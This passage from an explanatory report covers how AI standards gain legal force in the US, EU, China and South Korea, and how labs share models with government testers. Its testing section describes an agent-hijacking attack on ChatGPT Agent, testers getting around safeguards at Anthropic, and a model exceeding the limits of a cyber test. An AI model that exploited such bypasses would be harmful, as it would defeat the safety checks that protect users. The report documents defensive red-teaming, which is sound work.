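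This influence has legal limits. Under rules the federal banking agencies adopted in 2021, even their own supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law, and they can't penalise a bank just for departing from it. They can, however, act against unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who found that nobody had validated a bank's loan model would therefore need to explain why this endangered the bank or broke a law. Pointing out that the bank had missed some of the Treasury's 230 objectives wouldn't be enough. In practice, a bank may still prefer adopting a control to arguing with its examiner.

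### Evidence of reasonable care

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. A published standard can help show what reasonable care is. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), for example, the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed published construction safety codes as evidence, although they didn't have the force of law. Some courts, by contrast, treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself.

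Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine, and employees notice but nobody has the authority to switch it off. A customer who took the advice could cite the AI RMF, which recommends giving specific people this authority. The insurer could reply that few companies its size follow that recommendation, or that the customer would have been harmed before anyone could act. The jury could accept either argument. The framework would be one piece of evidence among several, and a lawyer would probably need an expert witness to explain how it applied.

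A document's status also affects how persuasive it is. A customer's lawyer could cite AI 800-1, NIST's guidelines on preventing misuse, but the developer would answer that NIST never finished them. A final guideline that many companies follow is stronger evidence of normal practice. A consensus standard may be stronger still, since the industry helped write it and can't easily call it unrealistic.

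Following a standard helps the defendant for the same reasons, but is rarely a complete defence. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

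This principle suits AI because models change faster than standards do. A developer might follow a benchmark guideline exactly while its staff had found a new way to get instructions for a weapon out of the model. Releasing the model anyway could be negligent even if the guideline didn't mention the problem. The hospital could also be negligent if it followed every recommendation for testing the triage model but ignored nurses' reports that the model was missing patients.

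The RAISE Act preserves this approach. It doesn't let people sue over violations, but its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. A developer that complied fully with the act could therefore still lose a negligence case.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the best-known lawsuits over harm from a chatbot, left these questions unanswered. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI over her son's suicide. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide what reasonable care required. Until courts decide more such cases, companies can only guess how much weight a judge or jury will give the AI RMF.

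### Promises to the public

A company can also create a duty by advertising that it follows a standard. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A misleading claim to follow a standard can therefore violate the Act even if the standard is voluntary.

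The FTC has applied this to voluntary frameworks outside AI. Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, publicly committed to the principles of Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring personal data from Europe. The FTC alleged that Flo broke several of those principles by sharing users' health information, and Flo settled in 2021.

The FTC can do the same with claims about AI testing. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content.

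A company's promise is easier to enforce when it can be checked. The claim "Our triage model identifies 95 percent of critically ill patients" can be checked with the right data, and so can a claim to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. "We follow the AI RMF" is harder to disprove, because the framework lets each organisation choose how to achieve the outcomes it lists. The FTC could probably win a case against a company that had done nothing to follow the framework, but a company that had done only a little might argue that its choices were reasonable.

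California and New York have added rules for frontier developers that ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. A false or misleading statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The rules apply whether or not a consumer relied on the statement, so they could cover a technical report that only researchers are likely to read.

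### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI separately. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a draft policy statement that a law like Colorado's could be "impliedly preempted", meaning federal law would override it where the two conflict.

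None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state laws. EPIC is largely right about the president, who can ask a court to strike down a state law but can't repeal it by order. The answer is less certain for the FTC, because a valid federal rule can override state law even if Congress didn't say so explicitly. But a policy statement isn't such a rule, and a court would decide for itself whether there was a conflict.

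The pressure may have had some effect without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and the state replaced it before any court decided the cases. Even earlier, the governor of Texas promised in the signing statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, agencies would do what was necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

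Congress could settle the matter, but its proposals have kept changing:

- In November 2025, Republican lawmakers again sought language to override enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported.
- A House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
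- A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws but give AI companies a federal duty of care, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- The House's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

The FRONTIER Act would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act most, because they regulate developers in these areas. The effect would depend largely on whether courts read "new" to exclude laws that states have already passed. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and state procurement, so negligence suits, ordinary consumer protection cases and state contracts would largely continue. Texas could probably keep its rules for companies that use AI. Federal purchasing, bank supervision and the FTC's own deception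 cases don't depend on state law.

The duty of care proposed in the Senate could give standards a larger role. If Congress required developers to take reasonable care without defining it, courts and regulators would need some way to judge what was reasonable, and NIST's guidelines would be an obvious choice.

As of late November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, was calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to start again. Under Trahan's approach, someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. This is easy for reporting deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. It would be much harder if New York required a detailed account of how a developer uses standards, while the federal law required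 a shorter account and an outside audit.

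## What legal effect do standards have under the EU AI Act and in Asia?

Under the EU AI Act, companies can choose whether to follow a standard. But if a company follows one that the European Commission has approved for this purpose, authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As of late November 2026, only one AI standard, on quality management, appears to have this status. China makes some of its AI standards compulsory, while South Korea sets duties in its AI law and mostly recommends standards rather than requiring them.

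### How a European standard gets its legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by setting broad goals in law, called essential requirements, and having standards organisations work out the technical details. The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, policing and emergency patient triage. The Act would therefore cover the hospital's triage model.

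The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For accuracy, it works like this:

1. *Requirement.* The Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a number.
2. *Request.* The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that supply the detail. It first did so in 2023 and replaced the request in 2025.
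3. *Drafting.* Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes the standards. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they don't vote or draft.
4. *Assessment.* Commission staff check each finished standard against the Act and the request.
5. *Citation.* If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. It is now a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of conformity.

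The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission's checklist calls for tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. NIST's proposed TEVV standard would have trouble meeting these criteria because it would let each organisation choose its own methods and thresholds. JTC 21 has also had trouble, and when about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

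### What the presumption is worth

Suppose a cited standard explained how to choose test cases for a triage model, calculate its error rates and report the uncertainty. If the vendor followed the standard, an authority that doubted the model's accuracy would need evidence that something was wrong. If the vendor used its own method, it would first have to convince the authority that the method was good enough.

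The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it. An authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

Standards also affect who checks a system. A company that sells a facial recognition system for a high-risk use can assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, providers assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards. If a triage model is also a medical device, its vendor follows the assessment procedure in medical device law.

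The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps a similar rule for some products that contain AI. Their manufacturers can avoid outside assessment if they use harmonised standards, but those standards, or the Commission's own specifications, must cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. No cited standard covers any of these requirements yet. If that is still true when the rules start to apply, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor because of a delay they didn't cause.

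The presumption doesn't prevent lawsuits. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, someone harmed by a triage model could still argue that the model was defective. Following a standard would help the vendor mainly by making it harder to show that the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule.

### If there is no standard

The legal requirements apply whether or not a standard exists. A provider with no standard to follow must describe in its technical documentation how it met each requirement, and list any other standards it used. The triage vendor could explain how it chose its 5,000 test cases, why it considers 95 percent an appropriate detection rate, and which statistical guidance it followed. This could be enough to comply, but the vendor wouldn't know until an authority reviewed the documentation.

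The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't meet the request or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

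The standards are already late enough for the European Commission to use this power, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This caution is understandable, since the Commission would have to answer the same technical questions that have delayed JTC 21.

### Ten areas and one cited standard

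The Commission's request covers ten areas. Three are mainly about TEVV:

| Area | TEVV? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | No | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Data governance and quality | No | Unfinished |
| Record keeping | No | Draft sent out in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
| Transparency | No | Unfinished |
| Human oversight | No | Unfinished |
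| Accuracy | Yes | Unfinished |
| Robustness | Yes | Unfinished |
| Cybersecurity | Partly | Draft sent out in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Quality management | No | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Yes | Unfinished |

The areas overlap somewhat. A quality management system must include procedures for testing and validation. The draft cybersecurity standard contains criteria for judging whether a safeguard achieves its goal, which is close to verification.

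CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission's first request had set a deadline of April 2025. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, controls a system over its life cycle and keeps documents. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it doesn't set out how to measure a system's accuracy, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is an exaggeration.

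JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Most of the published ones have no special status under the Act. For example, a 2024 technical report on conformity assessment describes the subject but sets no requirements that a company could follow to gain the presumption of conformity.

The drafts still in progress are well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment more than eight months late, and its logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, was more than 15 months late, according to their catalogue entries.

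To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let JTC 21 skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. But the committee then deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a hospital association spotted a serious gap during the enquiry, the first version could gain legal effect with the gap still in it.

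### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

The Omnibus gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the main reasons for postponing the rules. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final version sets fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

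The standards may be only just in time. The logging standard is due on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation, and at that pace the logging standard would gain legal effect around the start of September. Providers would then have three months to adapt their systems, and any further delay would shorten that period.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. This is fair for the core requirements for high-risk systems, most of which stay the same. But the standards process needed more time, and enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have left every provider to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy meant.

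The extra time also gives companies a reason to launch early. If a vendor starts selling a triage model in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough

Many companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Certification gives them no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the European Commission hasn't cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission decided that the standard was unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard's understanding of "risk" and its overall objective differ from the Act's.

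ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The two definitions can lead to different priorities. If the triage model's few failures mostly affect patients who need an interpreter, the vendor might see little risk to its business. The Act requires the vendor to consider the danger to those patients even if it would never lose a customer over the failures.

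The work behind a 42001 certificate is still useful, because an annex in CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286, *prEN 18286* (2025), shows how the two standards correspond. A certified company can use it to look for gaps instead of starting again. But even full compliance with EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for quality management, so the company would still have to show that its system was accurate and robust.

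### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the insurer's chatbot, have applied since August 2025 and don't depend on the high-risk standards. Providers must document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

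The Act requires providers of these larger models to do TEVV. They must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing. There is no harmonised standard for this, and the Commission's current request for standards covers only high-risk systems. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and other groups.

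The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must demonstrate it by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both still had to obey the Act.

The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council confirmed that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, but a signatory is not automatically presumed to comply with the Act in a dispute.

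Much of the Code concerns management rather than testing. Commitment 8, for example, requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a separate report on how to interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist. The need for such a report suggests that signatories can't always tell from the Code alone what they have to do.

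### When the AI Office can test a model

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has obtained from the provider isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

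For example, if a provider reported that its model couldn't help with cyberattacks but gave few details of its tests, the Office could ask for the records. If the records weren't enough to check the claim, the Office could run its own tests on the model. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

The Omnibus also put the Office in charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. If the insurer built its chatbot on another company's model, a national authority would remain responsible for it.

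For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that doesn't cooperate. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Office can make the promise legally binding, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

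### Do industry committees decide questions of rights?

A standard that explains what "appropriate" accuracy means partly determines how well the Act protects people. Suppose the triage model misses 3 percent of critically ill patients overall but 8 percent of those who need an interpreter. A standard could require the vendor to report only the overall rate, to report both rates, or to keep the gap between them below a limit. Choosing among these requirements is a decision about fairness, even if engineers make it while discussing metrics.

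Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

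The European Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the rulings don't cover drafts or minutes. It argued that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of its results. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The EU helps fund groups representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The small business group leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer group, ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

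The survey is weak evidence of balance. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients. Groups can also attend without having much influence. According to the Commission, the environmental group seems to follow the work without taking an active part in technical discussions.

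The Commission's power to refuse citation is a stronger safeguard. It could reject an accuracy standard that ignored differences between groups of patients, but it would find it harder to reject one that allowed a wide gap between them. The Act gives no figure for an acceptable gap, and the Commission says it can't interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but urged the Commission to push those bodies to be more transparent. Publishing committee members' affiliations would be a good start, since outsiders could then check whether industry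 dominates the committee.

### China's mandatory standards

Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with "GB", from recommended ones, which begin with "GB/T". Companies may not sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. The government must also make mandatory standards available for free, which avoids part of the European dispute.

The main example for AI is GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with government rules on the same subject. It requires visible or audible labels in many kinds of content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the content as AI-generated and record which company produced it. For example, the letters in a text label on an image must be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shortest side, which is 54 pixels for an image measuring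 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

An inspector can check this in seconds, but arguing over whether accuracy is "appropriate" could take months. Passing the check doesn't show that the label works, because viewers may not notice it and someone can crop it out before sharing the image. The EU also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, but it leaves more of the technical choices to providers and a voluntary code. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

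"Recommended" standards can be hard to avoid in China too. In 2025 the government turned TC260's requirements for generative AI services, with their test questions and pass marks, into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Many public chatbots have to go through a security assessment and register with the authorities. A provider that ignored the standard would have to find another way to persuade officials that its service was safe.

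### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties don't depend on any standard. Providers must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in healthcare, hiring and lending. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry.

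The ministry can publish AI standards and recommend that companies follow them. Providers of high-impact AI should try to obtain verification or certification beforehand, but the Act doesn't make this a condition of selling a system. It does direct public bodies to give priority to certified products when they use high-impact AI. The triage vendor could therefore sell an uncertified model in South Korea, but might lose a public hospital's contract to a certified competitor.

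The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. For a large company, the prospect of public contracts is probably a stronger reason to get certified than the fine.

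## What must developers do in practice?

The large AI laboratories give the US centre models to test by agreement, because no law requires them to. A small company that sells, say, a hiring tool will probably never deal with a government testing institute, but it needs a file of evidence about its own product to show to customers, regulators and perhaps a court.

### What the laboratories have agreed to

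OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each promised the US AI Safety Institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also agreed to work with the institute on research into measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

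By May 2026 both companies had updated memoranda of understanding, as a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same month. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part, so a developer that signs may be sharing its model with agencies beyond the centre.

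In its announcements, NIST does not say how long before release the centre gets a model or whether the centre can publish results without the developer's consent. NIST also mentions no power to delay a release. If the centre finds a problem, it can tell the developer, and NIST expects "voluntary product improvements" to follow.

### A test that led to a fix

The clearest public example concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and log in to websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what happened in July 2025:

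1. The centre used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version.
2. It found two security flaws, but at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker.
3. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking. The full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.
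4. The centre reported the attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The product was already public when the centre completed the attack, so a test that ended on release day would have missed it.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI over a longer period that year to test its safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led the company to change its software or retrain the systems that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way around them, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). NIST also credits the centre's work with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. None of these accounts is independent, since NIST and the companies all benefit if the collaboration looks successful.

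A broader survey, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, is less encouraging. It reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and other organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have acted on more of the findings than this suggests, because the survey counts a flaw fixed without an announcement as no response. Still, outsiders usually can't tell whether a test made any difference.

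### Two releases under government pressure

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models and asked another company to hold back a release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past its safeguards and have it look for software flaws. On 12 June the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

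Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and it stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic argued that the original problem was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws. The centre's tests helped to check the fix, but Amazon's report had revealed the problem.

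On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested this (Fortune, 2026). The centre carried out more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

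A laboratory could probably refuse a test under the framework that the Trump administration finished in August and win in court. An analysis on Lawfare concludes that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't fit neatly into the Defense Production Act, a law the president can use to direct industry in the interest of national defence. But the government has other powers, including export controls, and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its newest products for more than two weeks, so few companies would want to risk refusing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore only slightly overstates the pressure on developers when it calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

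### What a laboratory gives up, gains and can refuse

Developers mainly have to share confidential material and staff time. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, internal policies, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor users. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to some models, engineers to work alongside the testers, computing power, and its reports on misuse before publication. A letter from the commerce secretary reportedly says that Anthropic will also collaborate with the government on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

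Testing can also create new problems. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that its models were among those that had exceeded the limits of a routine cyber test. OpenAI then had an incident to investigate, even though someone else was running its models.

In return, a laboratory gets its models tested by skilled attackers who know about threats that private testers may not. The laboratory may also prefer a single federal evaluator to many state ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued for federal evaluation in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The analyst Nick Patience told CIO Dive that a vendor's testing agreement is a form of "political insurance" for companies buying AI. That protection is limited, since the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 even though the company had been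 working with the centre since 2024.

A laboratory can formally decline any test, and Third Way, a think tank that wants compulsory testing, objects that companies can withdraw at any time. In September, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, when testing Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, a US official said that letting American testers go first was the policy for "every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

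Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the White House's unpublished framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments. A laboratory with agreements in two countries may therefore be unable to honor both.

### A hiring tool in three places

Suppose a 60-person company in Texas sells a tool that ranks job applications. It has customers in Texas, Colorado and Germany, and it builds the tool on a language model rented from a large developer. The Texas law already applies, and the Colorado and EU rules are due to take effect in 2027.

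| Evidence | What the company writes down | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The tool ranks applications for office jobs, and a recruiter makes every decision | All three |
| Risk assessment | Who could lose out, how badly, and what the company does about it | All three |
| Test plan and results | Criteria chosen in advance, and results for each group with their uncertainty | All three |
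| Data and model documentation | Where the data came from, which model the tool uses, and known weaknesses | All three |
| Monitoring | How often recruiters overrule the tool, and how its rankings change | All three |
| Incident handling | Who can switch the tool off, and whom the company must tell | All three |
| NIST record | Which actions in the generative AI profile the company took, and why it skipped others | Texas only |
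| State consumer procedures | How the company and its customers meet Colorado's rules on transparency and consumer rights | Colorado only |
| EU formalities | Quality management system, declaration of conformity, CE marking, registration and an EU representative | Germany only |

The six shared items have different legal force in each place. EU law will require all of them. Texas requires none in advance, but the attorney general can ask for much of the same evidence after a complaint. Colorado requires documentation but no formal risk programme. A company that prepares to meet the EU requirements in Germany will therefore have most of what it needs for Texas and Colorado.

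The company can't simply reuse its American test results, though. Many German applicants qualify for office jobs through an apprenticeship instead of a degree, and a tool tested only on American applications might rank them too low. The risk assessment should list this problem, and the test plan should include German applications.

Now suppose the company tests 800 past applications to see whether the tool treats older people differently. It recommends interviews for 180 of 600 applicants under 50 (30 percent) and 48 of 200 applicants aged 50 or over (24 percent). The older group's rate is 0.8 times the younger group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.61 to 1.05. The tool may be recommending older people almost 40 percent less often, or there may be no real difference. The company should report the interval and test more applications from older people. Because that group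 is smaller, adding to it would reduce the uncertainty fastest.

The company also has to check whether the tool finds good candidates, since a tool that picked people at random would treat both age groups equally. It could ask two recruiters to judge the same 800 applications without seeing the rankings. At five minutes per application, this would take about 133 hours between them and cost around €8,000 at €60 an hour.

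The 0.8 ratio would concern an employer more under German law than under the Texas law. The Texas law bans developing a tool with the intent to discriminate, and a gap between groups isn't enough by itself to prove intent. German equality law also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without good reason.

Incident handling also differs. Under the EU rules, a serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the company usually has at most 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. If monitoring shows that the tool is pushing older applicants down the list, the company needs to know quickly who will decide whether this is a serious incident.

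### What crosswalks can and can't do

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. NIST has published several, including one it developed with Singapore that links the AI RMF to that country's AI Verify framework. The hiring company can use a crosswalk to avoid writing the same document twice. If a Texan customer asks about the AI RMF and a German customer asks about the AI Act, the company may be able to send both the same test report.

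Two clauses can cover the same subject and still require different things, as this small crosswalk shows:

| AI RMF | EU AI Act | What the match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | Article 10: examine datasets for bias | Testing the tool's recommendations doesn't show what is in its training data |
| Manage 2.4: be able to switch off a failing system | Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it | The company's own off switch doesn't help a recruiter who needs to overrule one ranking |
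| Manage 4.3: communicate incidents and errors | Article 73: report serious incidents | The Act specifies an authority and a deadline |

A company that marked the right-hand clauses as met because it had met the left-hand ones would have three gaps in its evidence. Adding a column to any crosswalk for the work that remains after each match would help.

Crosswalks also don't transfer legal effects such as the EU's presumption of conformity. And they go out of date, so a table based on an old version of NIST's generative AI profile could mislead a company that wants to use the Texas defence.

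### Who tests when the model is someone else's?

The developer of the language model tests its general abilities and some of its dangers. A government institute may also have tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither test shows whether the hiring tool treats apprenticeships fairly, so the company has to test that itself. Marks likewise says that vendors' reports may contain impressive benchmark results but reveal little about the customer's own use.

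EU law divides the duties in a similar way. The hiring company sells the tool under its own name, so it is the provider and must show that the whole system complies. The model's developer must give it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and monitor how it works. If the employer rebrands the tool as its own or changes it substantially, the provider's duties can pass to the employer.

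Adapting the language model doesn't usually make the hiring company responsible for the model as well. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a company as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A 60-person company is very unlikely to use that much.

A more likely problem is that the developer updates the model and the rankings change. The hiring company's test results may then no longer apply to the product it sells. The company should try to get a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version for some time and requires the developer to give notice of changes and report serious faults. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can keep a few hundred test applications and rerun them every week, which would at least reveal a large change.

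### What it costs, and whether it changes anything

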